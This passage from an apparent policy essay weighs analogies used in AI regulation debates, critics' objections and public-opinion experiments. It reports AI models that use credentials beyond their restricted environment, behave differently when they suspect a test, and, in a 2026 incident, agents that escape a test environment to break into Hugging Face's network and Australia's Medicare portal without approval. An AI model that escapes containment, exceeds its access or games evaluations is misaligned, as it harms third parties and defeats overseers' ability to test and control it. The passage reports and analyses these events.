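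### Use inside the company

AI companies use new models in their own research before releasing them, and the models may write code or run experiments with fewer safeguards during that time. This internal use can be dangerous. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited access to the internet. A rule that applies only to release would not cover this internal use. Trump's order has this gap because its 30 days count back from the date a developer shares a model with trusted partners.

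The medical precedent is better on timing than critics suggest, because the FDA's control begins before the first human trial, years before a drug goes on sale. An equivalent for AI would require a developer to submit its evidence before giving a new model to its own researchers. Inspectors would need access to the company's internal systems, and developers would probably resist that more strongly than a test before release. OpenAI's new review happens at the right time, before staff use a model, but the company carries it out itself.

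### Models that suspect a test

Unlike drugs, some AI models can recognise when they are being tested, and they may behave better when they do. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than the company's other recent models did, which made its real-world behaviour harder to predict (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting*, 2026). In one set of tests, the model used credentials or files from outside its restricted environment in 3.1% of scenarios. If it suspected it was being tested, that figure may understate how often it would do so in ordinary use.

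Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases, an early version of the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. A good score is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for a model that never considered the possibility, although the finding does not prove that the model behaved differently as a result.

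Patients who know they are taking a new drug may feel better for that reason alone, so medical researchers hide who received the drug and who received the placebo. AI testers can similarly try to hide that a model is being tested by making their scenarios look like real work, but a more capable model may notice smaller clues. Testers can also examine records of how people use a model, as the FDA relies on reports from doctors after a drug goes on sale. Those records arrive too late to inform a decision about release, although a company could gather some earlier by giving the model to a small group of users first.

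## Why did opponents reject the comparisons?

Opponents of the comparisons with nuclear material, pathogens, aircraft and medicines had broader objections than the difficulty of regulating a model that recognises a test. Some thought the danger was speculative. Others expected licences to protect the largest companies, or feared that talk of catastrophe would distract from harms AI already causes. Governments without frontier AI also worried that a regime modelled on nuclear non-proliferation would divide countries into haves and have-nots. Few critics held all of these views, and many wanted other kinds of AI rules.

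### Is the danger speculative?

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was Meta's chief AI scientist when the comparisons became common. In June 2023 he called the idea of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous". In February 2024 he called the comparison with nuclear weapons "ridiculous", arguing that AI makes people smarter while nuclear weapons exist to destroy cities (Wodecki, *AI vs. Nuclear Weapons*, 2024). According to Gizmodo, he also said that regulating AI in 2023 would be like regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them.

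The history of jets only partly supports him. American officials had certified aircraft since the 1920s, and governments signed the Chicago Convention in 1944, eight years before the British Comet became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. Two Comets broke up in 1954 because of metal fatigue that engineers had not understood well enough. Regulators could not have written good rules on metal fatigue in jets in advance, but they already had the authority to ground the Comet and revise the rules afterwards.

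Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that it is a category error to fear that software will want to kill people, because software is not alive and has no wants. He also asked what evidence would show people who believe in the danger that they were wrong. That is a fair demand, because if the danger appears only once it is too late to act, no reassuring evidence can count against it.

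Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most careful version of this objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control. They distinguish two kinds of probability. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its path was already set, and further measurements settled whether it would hit. But if an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, more measurement will not settle whether war will happen, because that depends on future events.

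Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if, like the risk from the asteroid, it may turn out to have been zero. They include catastrophic misalignment, a disaster caused by AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. In their view, ranking AI beside nuclear war compares a danger that may not exist with one known to exist.

They also distrust the probabilities that forecasters attach to AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but AI catastrophe has no past cases and no reliable model. Estimates therefore differ by orders of magnitude. If one forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% and another at 10%, the expected loss among eight billion people is 8 million lives on the first estimate and 800 million on the second. Supporters of regulation can reply that even 8 million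 justifies strict rules, but Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the effect of such rules is just as uncertain, and that restricting AI to a few companies might increase the danger.

Finally, they expect ordinary caution to catch dangerous systems early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws on the way, its owner would switch it off long before trusting it with anything important.

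The table compares some of the claims from 2023 with what has happened since. It includes a poll of chief executives that Taylor (2023) describes in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*.

| Claim in 2023 | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Almost half of the chief executives polled feared that AI could destroy humanity in five to ten years | Too early to judge, since the period ends between 2028 and 2033 |
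| Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out biological attacks | In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that its newest model gave significant help with such weapons |
| Altman and his colleagues thought AI might exceed experts in most fields within ten years | In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI that greatly speeds up research |
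| LeCun dismissed fears of an AI takeover | No takeover has occurred, but AI agents have broken out of a test and into another company's network |

That break-in happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability. The agents exploited flaws in the test environment, reached the internet and entered the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. No human knew of or approved this, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026). The agents did not copy themselves, and their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Platformer, OpenAI later let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, study the incident for six days, and they published a 91-page report.

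LeCun has not changed his mind. In Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), he says the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" in a badly designed test environment, and that such incidents are "totally preventable". He may well be right about the cause, but the 2004 SARS infections at the Beijing laboratory were preventable too, and preventable accidents are usually an argument for stricter containment. In 2024 LeCun accepted rules for AI products but not for research. Rules limited to products would not have covered this attack, which came from a company's internal tests.

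The incident also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 claim that AI's risks arise mainly when people use it, and much less while companies develop it. It does not refute their doubts about superintelligence, since the agents were carrying out a hacking exercise in the wrong place and had not formed a plan against humanity.

Their position has moved somewhat. In July 2026 Narayanan told a conference, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that the "normal technology" view holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that automates AI research. By November he and Kapoor were starting an organisation whose research would include how to measure progress towards such automation (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think institutions will limit how fast it changes society. In their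 first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by AI agents. That result applies to mid-2026 models, and they plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

Others still reject the premise. The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in September that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, and that AI companies avoid the problem by assuming their models will work it out (Newport, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale*, 2026). Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, takes a middle position, separating AI's direction from its speed and scale. The events of 2026 support those who worried about the direction, but they have not shown that extinction is likely, and the comparison with nuclear war depends on the scale.

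### Would licences protect the largest companies?

On 29 October 2023, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting "regulatory capture", which means bending an industry's rules to one's own advantage (Futurism). Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, also suspected large technology companies of manipulating the debate to dominate the market, according to DailyAI.

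The economic argument is that licences would burden small companies more than large ones. If a licence cost $10 million a year in tests, lawyers and paperwork, it would take 0.1% of revenue from a company that earns $10 billion, but 20% from one that earns $50 million. Licences could do even more harm to open models, whose weights anyone can download. Developers cannot recall these models or monitor how people use them, so a licence that required either would amount to a ban.

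Two days after LeCun's post and one day before the Bletchley summit, opponents of tight control published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* (2023), which Mozilla hosted and more than 1,800 people signed. The signatories accepted that open models carry risks but said proprietary ones do too. They called the belief that only tight, proprietary control could protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They argued that open models let independent researchers find problems, help regulators monitor large systems, and allow new companies to enter the market.

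LeCun and Ng signed, as did people from Mistral and Hugging Face, whose businesses depend on open models. Commercial interest cannot explain the whole list, because Narayanan, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute also signed. The signatories also included Jean-Noël Barrot, then France's digital minister, and Anne Bouverot, who later became President Macron's envoy for the Paris summit. The summit's statement favoured a market not dominated by a few companies.

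The letter warned against "the wrong kind of regulation" but did not reject regulation itself. The next month, Mozilla told American senators that binding rules should be part of the answer.

The companies' lobbying does not fit the charge of regulatory capture well. In June 2023, a month after Altman asked the Senate to require licences, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose systems like GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. The next year California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down, and would have exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophes. Mozilla, Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI objected on behalf of open-source developers (Mozilla, 2024), but OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Anthropic asked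 for changes and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The governor vetoed the bill.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the milder successor to SB 1047, in 2025. The same year, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI helped fund a political group with more than $100 million in funding that opposed strict state AI laws. In 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Companies that wanted rules to hold back competitors would probably not have spent so much fighting them. The accusation of wanting such rules fits Anthropic better, although the rules it supports also apply to Anthropic.

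The laws that passed also make simple regulatory capture less likely. Neither California nor New York requires a licence, and both reserve their main duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, a threshold that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic far exceed. A start-up with revenue of $50 million does not have to publish a safety framework, and neither does a university laboratory. California counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large firm cannot avoid these duties by moving its research into a small subsidiary. Many of the challengers that Ng and LeCun wanted to protect are therefore largely exempt.

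This protection would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model from most of the duties, and more small companies will be able to build one as training becomes cheaper. The objection about competition still counts against the international licensing plan of Trager and colleagues, whose threshold of 10²⁴ operations would now cover many small developers.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticizes the companies' influence on different grounds. It argues that AI developers compare their products' risks to those of the nuclear age but set the acceptable level of risk themselves, contrary to long-established practice in dangerous industries. This criticism is easier to document than the claim that the companies conspired against start-ups. Under the Seoul commitments, each company defined "intolerable" risk for itself, and California's law leaves most of the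 thresholds to the developer.

The attack on Hugging Face gave supporters of open models some new evidence. The company's security team wanted to use AI in its response, but the safeguards on American models got in the way, so it turned to an open Chinese model (Forlini, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026). Independent access to a capable model helped the defenders, as the 2023 letter had predicted. But an attacker could also strip the safeguards from an open model and use it. American developers could hinder defenders less by giving vetted security teams a less restricted version of their models.

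### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

In July 2023 Sarah Myers West, the managing director of AI Now, said that much of the debate about extinction was "more rhetoric than grounded analysis" (AI Now Institute, *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence*, 2023). Critics who shared this view pointed out that legislators and journalists have limited time. If they spend it on future machines, they may neglect people who have already lost a job or a welfare payment because of faulty software.

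Nuclear language can also make AI companies seem indispensable. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects to a story in which godlike AI is inevitable and only its makers can keep humanity safe. People who accept that story are likely to consult the makers first about the rules. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, thinks both utopian and apocalyptic metaphors misdirect public concern.

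Gary Marcus makes this objection even though he supports regulation. He had asked the Senate for a safety review like the FDA's. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Marcus replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that AI is already causing harm, and that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made matters worse.

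LeCun raised the same point in Cannes in 2024. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised a letter asking for a pause in AI development, replied that talk of existential risk had also brought more attention to bias and privacy. He cited the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI, which dealt with both kinds of harm (Wodecki).

Later legislation mostly supports Brakel. In autumn 2025 California enacted SB 53, on catastrophic risks, and within weeks a law requiring companion chatbots to have safeguards for users who talk about suicide. In May 2025 President Trump signed a law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, but Congress has still not passed a law on catastrophic risks from AI. Survey experiments, which test the effect on public opinion directly, have also found little sign that one concern crowds out the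 other.

Britain's institute is a better example for the critics. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Officials had a limited budget and chose national security. So the distraction can happen within one organisation, even if it is hard to find across a whole legislature.

The line between present and future harms is also less clear now. When an OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare portal, it did the kind of thing that people worried about loss of control had warned about. The incident also raised an ordinary question about the privacy of medical records.

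### Would a treaty divide countries into haves and have-nots?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers only countries that had tested a weapon before 1967. India, which first tested a nuclear device in 1974, has never joined. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended India's nuclear tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998). He argued that a few countries could not rely on nuclear weapons for their own permanent security while forbidding them to everyone else.

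The same argument applies with more force to AI. Going without nuclear weapons doesn't make a country's hospitals or schools worse, but going without frontier AI might leave it behind in medicine, science and industry, so its government would give up far more by accepting a similar treaty. China used this reasoning in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which claimed an equal right for all countries to develop and use AI and opposed exclusive groups that held others back. China had its own motive, since American export controls were cutting it off from advanced chips. But many developing countries agreed, and in July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping them build their own AI capacity.

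Governments can point to two American policies that treated countries in this way. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely, most other countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland, faced limits, and China, Russia and some others remained largely shut out. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. Then in June 2026 it briefly barred all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries, from two of Anthropic's models.

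Defenders of non-proliferation can reply that the nuclear treaty succeeded despite its inequality. Nearly every country joined, partly because each gained if its neighbours also went without nuclear weapons, and members kept the right to peaceful nuclear energy. An AI treaty could offer a similar exchange, as the "Chips for Peace" proposal does. But the comparison fails if the restricted technology is also the beneficial one. Power stations can run on uranium that is useless for a bomb, whereas the same AI model may find both new medicines and software flaws.

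A government that dislikes this division can choose another precedent. The Chemical Weapons Convention imposes the same prohibitions on all its members, and ICAO audits rich and poor countries against the same standards. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) also recommended other precedents. It rejected the nuclear analogy because dozens of companies and countries develop AI, and proposed norms of responsible behaviour drawn from work on cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons. Equal rules would not remove the existing inequality, since a few companies in the United States and China build most frontier models.

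### The opponents' own comparisons

Critics who rejected the nuclear precedent often proposed another. Comparing something to a familiar and harmless practice can weaken support for a new norm, just as an alarming comparison can strengthen it. In the dispute over "female circumcision", for example, the term likened the practice to male circumcision and so made it seem less harmful.

LeCun's favourite comparison is with the printing press. In Cannes he likened tighter AI rules to the Ottoman Empire's ban on printing, which he said had served to keep control and protect a group with a vested interest. He returned to the printing press in a 2026 speech at the United Nations, where he also spoke of "medieval obscurantism" (Belshaw, *On the importance of Open Source AI*, 2026). The argument starts from a norm most people accept, that governments should not suppress books, and concludes that if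 AI spreads knowledge as books do, governments should leave open models alone. It therefore has every part of a norm graft. The resemblance is open to dispute, because a book does not carry out a cyberattack for its reader. Historians also disagree about whether the sultans ever banned printing outright.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to compare AI with encryption. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they recount how the American government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving the police secret access, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later removed most of the restrictions, and encryption made online banking and shopping possible. Encryption resembles AI more closely than plutonium does because encryption and AI are both software that people can copy.

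Instead of restriction, the opponents prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand an attack, whoever carries it out. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen their orders, and hospitals could get help finding flaws in their own software. The opponents point out that automated tools have for years found software flaws faster than any human. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders gained more from them than attackers did. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because those tools only report flaws, while OpenAI's agents went on to use the flaws they had found.

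In Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance compared AI with the steam engine, a source of wealth that no sensible government would have stifled at the start. But the steam engine is also a precedent for licensing. After years of deadly boiler explosions on riverboats, Congress passed a law in 1852 that required boiler inspections and licences for the engineers who ran the engines.

### Who rejects regulation, and who only the precedent?

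| Critic | What the critic rejects | What the critic accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | New restrictions on developing AI | Existing laws against crimes that people commit with AI |
| LeCun | The nuclear comparison, and rules on research | Rules on products |
| Mozilla | Tight proprietary control of AI | Binding rules, with privacy, openness and transparency as principles |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Non-proliferation, including licences to build powerful AI | Incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, transparency |
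| Marcus | Predictions that AI will kill everyone by 2030 | Safety review before wide release |
| AI Now | Speculation about extinction | Making companies prove that their products are safe and work |

Only Andreessen comes close to rejecting new regulation altogether. Francesca Rossi, who led IBM's work on AI ethics, shared LeCun's position in Cannes. She thought nuclear weapons were a poor comparison because they are one application of a wider technology, while AI has many applications. But she did not object to rules on how companies use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite other precedents with approval, including the FDA's supervision of medical devices. They also credit American aviation rules of 2016 with helping the drone industry grow, because businesses then knew what was legal.

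Opponents object to licences partly on grounds of political legitimacy. They argue that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a belief that reasonable people can reject. Someone who does not expect superintelligence has no reason to accept a licence designed to stop it. A duty to report incidents is easier to justify to both sides because it is useful whether or not superintelligence arrives.

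Altman has changed position twice. He asked for licences in 2023, then warned against prior approval in 2025 for the sake of American leadership. In September 2026 he wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asked for the government's help with international coordination, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He was supporting slower development, not renewing his call for a licensing agency. Jensen Huang, who heads the chip company Nvidia and sells hardware that a slowdown would make less valuable, continued to call the risks overblown.

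### The American government's line

Vance's speech in Paris turned several of these objections into government policy. He said that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (Vance, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*) and warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). He also used the argument about capture, saying that when a large established company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company (Vance, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He added, however, that his position did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window" (quoted in Hodges, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, 2025).

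The government held this position for more than a year. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". The June 2026 executive order provided for testing new models only with the developers' consent.

On 14 September 2026, after Amodei and Altman had called for slower development, President Trump went much further than Vance. He wrote on social media that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and called himself the "Hoax Buster". He compared the fears with warnings about climate change, which he also rejects (RTL Today, *'I am the hoax buster'*, 2026). This was adjacency in reverse, because linking the new concern to an older one that many of his supporters already dismissed gave them a reason to dismiss the new one too.

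Trump's argument also contradicted Vance's. Vance had suspected that big companies wanted regulation because they would profit from it, but Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Both men feared losing to China, though, and Trump told the United Nations a week later that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins (Sinha).

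Trump was open to some control of AI. In the September posts he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and he took credit for stopping Anthropic from doing harm. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

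The two November statements are compatible if a guardrail is a decision the president makes case by case and regulation is a rule that binds him as well as the companies. The June ban on Anthropic's models was a guardrail in this sense. Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on a feared harm, burdens people who would not be responsible for that harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The June ban did all three, so the administration that rejected FDA-style approval had used a more drastic power.

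## Do comparisons change what people support?

Supporters and opponents of AI rules have both chosen their comparisons carefully, so they evidently expect comparisons to persuade people. But a speaker may attach a comparison to a rule that people already wanted, in which case the comparison didn't cause their support. Experiments can distinguish these possibilities for members of the public, while for governments the evidence has to come from documents and the order of events.

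### Fifty-five analogies

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (2023). They include a brain, a black box, a weapon, a pollutant and the new electricity. Maas notes what each one emphasises to policymakers. A comparison with nuclear weapons draws attention to races between states and the spread of the technology to new countries. Calling AI a product suggests using product-safety law, which Maas warns may not cover dangers that arise during development.

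Maas describes five ways in which analogies can affect policy:

- They influence what people invent and pay for. The phrase "computer on wheels" reportedly helped keep engineers interested in electric cars after General Motors cancelled an early model.
- They affect which academic fields study a technology, and with what methods.
- They help decide whether an issue reaches the political agenda. A vague term such as "ethical AI" can also hold together a coalition whose members want different things.
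- They direct policymakers towards some problems and solutions. Comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified organisms influenced the early debate on nanotechnology, and naming the IAEA or CERN as a model affects whether a new international body seems necessary or feasible.
- They guide courts. Artists suing the makers of image generators have called these programs collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Others prefer to describe an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, which would make copyright infringement harder to prove.

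Most of Maas's evidence is case histories, which rarely show what would have happened without the analogy. For example, the American military treated the internet as "cyberspace", another domain of war like land or sea, and Maas says this supported the creation of US Cyber Command. But the military was also facing more cyberattacks, and might have created a similar command under another name.

Maas cites one experiment, from 2011, in which Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave students a report on crime in an invented city. Some students read that crime was a beast and others that it was a virus. The "beast" readers were more likely to recommend tougher enforcement, but 56% of the "virus" readers recommended it too, according to National Geographic's *Is crime a virus or a beast?* Only 3% of the students mentioned the metaphor when asked what had influenced them, so people may be unable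 to report accurately how a comparison affects them.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) disputed the result in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, after four follow-up experiments found no effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* with new data in which the metaphors still made a difference, although opinion on crime had shifted in the meantime. Any effect of metaphor on opinion seems to depend heavily on the materials and on what people already think.

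### Experiments on AI

The largest experiments on how people respond to AI warnings tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) recruited 10,800 people online for three studies between February and June 2024. The first and third studies included only Americans, and the second included equal numbers of Americans and Britons. Participants read five headlines with short summaries about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none. All groups then rated what AI was capable of causing. The second and third studies also asked how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

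Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group rated as more likely than existential ones. The second study came closest to showing that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms. Ratings of the impact of those harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the fall narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests and did not recur in the larger third study.

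The correction was necessary because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of the effects were real, a 5% significance threshold would produce about three false positives on average (69 × 0.05 = 3.45).

These studies provide good evidence about distraction but less evidence about regulation. The second study measured support for AI policies, but the article's main text reports only the ratings of risks and benefits. The researchers also varied the kind of danger people read about rather than the precedent for dealing with it.

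In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested warnings together with pictures in a survey of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Some participants read that AI "could spell the end of humanity", some that it could solve many of the world's problems, some both statements and some neither. They also saw pictures of virtual assistants, friendly robots or menacing machines from films, including a Terminator, or saw no picture.

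People who read the hopeful sentence supported AI more than those who read the warning, but neither group differed significantly from people who read no statement. The gap between the two groups was small, at 0.17 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each, the one who had read the hopeful sentence would be more supportive about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the sentences had no effect. The pictures had no significant effect on their own, but support was lowest among people who saw the film machines along with the warning.

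This result suggests that *Terminator* pictures, which some people blame for damaging the campaign against autonomous weapons, do little by themselves but may strengthen an alarming message. However, Bingaman and colleagues asked about developing, funding and banning AI, and someone can support its development while wanting strict rules. They also tested single sentences, whereas politicians and newspapers repeat their comparisons for years.

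Framing can affect support for regulation. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulating AI. But those messages gave people information about AI's effects, which may persuade differently from a comparison with medicines or reactors.

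### What polls can add

Pollsters have asked directly about one precedent, the FDA's regulation of medicines. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 2,444 American adults and estimated that 70% of the public wanted a federal agency to regulate AI in a similar way. Monmouth University had asked a very similar question in January and found 55% in favour. A Harris-MITRE poll from November 2022, which asked about government regulation in general, found 82% in favour.

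The polls show that an FDA-style agency was popular, but they can't show whether the comparison made it popular. Both polls that mentioned the FDA found less than 82% support, but the two polls with similar wording differ by 15 points, more than the 12 points between 70% and 82%. The polls also used different samples and dates, and ChatGPT appeared during the same months.

The extinction statement of May 2023 raises the same problem. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The most common objection, from 36% of those who disagreed, was that other priorities mattered more, and many of them named climate change. Placing AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war invited people to rank the dangers, and some ranked AI lower. In the April poll, 42% chose nuclear war as the most likely cause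 of human extinction and only 4% chose AI. The statement's organisers were therefore relying on a fear that most people did not yet have about AI. Nobody can tell whether the comparison increased or reduced support for the statement, because there was no version without it.

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about different dangers, from a list of 18, and asked which would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and those about existential risk came last. Respondents had to choose between messages, so one that came last could still persuade people. The result also suits the researchers' argument that campaigns should concentrate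 on everyday harms.

### The missing experiment

Researchers published dozens of papers on AI metaphors in 2025, as the blog Making Science Public (2025) observed. Experiments that randomly vary the *precedent* and then measure support for a particular AI rule remain very hard to find. The nearest designs vary something else:

- *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has people judge proposals that differ in their purpose, in whether governments or companies develop them, and in whether they apply nationally or internationally.
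- *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) varies whether a text describes AI in human terms.
- *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gave AI experts one of four readings. One was an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy that mainly warns about other technologies, but the readings also differed in author, style and argument.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Everyone would read the same proposal, for example that independent experts must test a model before its release. One group would read that medicines already face such a rule, another would read the same about aircraft, a third about nuclear plants, and a fourth would see no comparison. If the true effect were as small as the one that Bingaman and colleagues found, each group would need roughly 540 people for an 80% chance of detecting it:

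2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.17² ≈ 540

Four groups would need just under 2,200 people, about as many as took part in the April 2023 poll. Also asking how much people trust the FDA or the nuclear regulator would test whether a precedent changes support only among those who respect it.

Even a clear result would apply mainly to the public. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when voters give an issue low priority, politicians, officials and interest groups largely decide the policy. They found that worldwide Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches rose in August 2025, when the press reported that a teenager had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. The governments at the early summits were therefore under little public pressure, and any comparison that mattered there had to persuade officials.

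### Other causes of the same rules

Nobody can rerun the Seoul summit without the nuclear comparisons. Researchers can still ask whether something else would have produced the same rules.

Companies may have promoted the ideas that suited them, which would explain why thresholds they set for themselves spread quickly while a regulator's power to refuse a release did not. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and AI firms also use talk of an arms race with China to hold back regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said the way to win was to "outrace them in innovation". But company interests don't explain the laws in California and New York well, since much of the industry's money went into opposing strict state rules.

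Political goals can also determine which part of a precedent people use. Gibbons notes that in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI. In February 2025 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The commission's report names its precedent, but no summit declaration names the IAEA as one. Others had drawn on nuclear history for inspections rather than a race, so the comparison alone cannot have determined the commission's policy.

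Visible incidents are a stronger rival explanation for the events of 2026. The consultancy Engagious held focus groups that summer in which conservative and liberal Americans used dials to record their reactions to a script. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), warnings from company leaders failed to convince conservatives in July that catastrophic risks were plausible. The August script, which described the break-in at Hugging Face instead, was much more persuasive. Engagious had changed other parts of the script too, and it reports no control group or number of participants, so the size of the effect is unknown. The July participants supported the script's six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so belief in the danger may affect support less than campaigners assume.

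Incidents can explain why Congress revived its licensing and testing bills in 2026, but not the Seoul commitments or California's law, which both came before the break-in.

Advances in capability may have caused both the comparisons and the rules. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within seven months politicians were comparing AI with reactors and proposing agencies for it. The comparisons and proposals would have appeared together even if neither had influenced the other. Similarly, in spring 2026, Hassett's comparison with drugs and Trump's testing order both followed news of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do. The order concentrates on hacking, the ability that had caused the alarm, and does not introduce drug-style approval, so the new capability explains its content better than the FDA comparison does.

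Finally, regulators often extend laws they already have. The European Commission based its first draft of the AI Act on product-safety law in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Maas explains that this approach is attractive because extending an existing law by analogy is usually easier than writing a new one, and negotiating a new treaty is harder still. In these cases, an analogy matters mainly because it connects AI to powers that officials already hold. The nuclear and aviation precedents give AI regulators few such powers to use, since no nuclear or aviation authority has general power over AI models.

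Several of these causes can operate at once. Legislators may act when they do because of an incident, but base what they write on a precedent. The clearest sign of a precedent's influence would therefore be a detail that makes more sense in the older field than in AI. For example, the first of Anthropic's safety levels was for harmless systems. A company worried about catastrophe hardly needed such a level, but it matches the first biosafety level.

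### Where did the risk threshold come from?

The threshold in the Seoul commitments is a useful test case. Its key word, "intolerable", resembles the language of British nuclear regulation. A historian would look for four kinds of evidence to establish that the idea came from that regulation.

| Evidence | What would support a nuclear origin | What is known |
|---|---|---|
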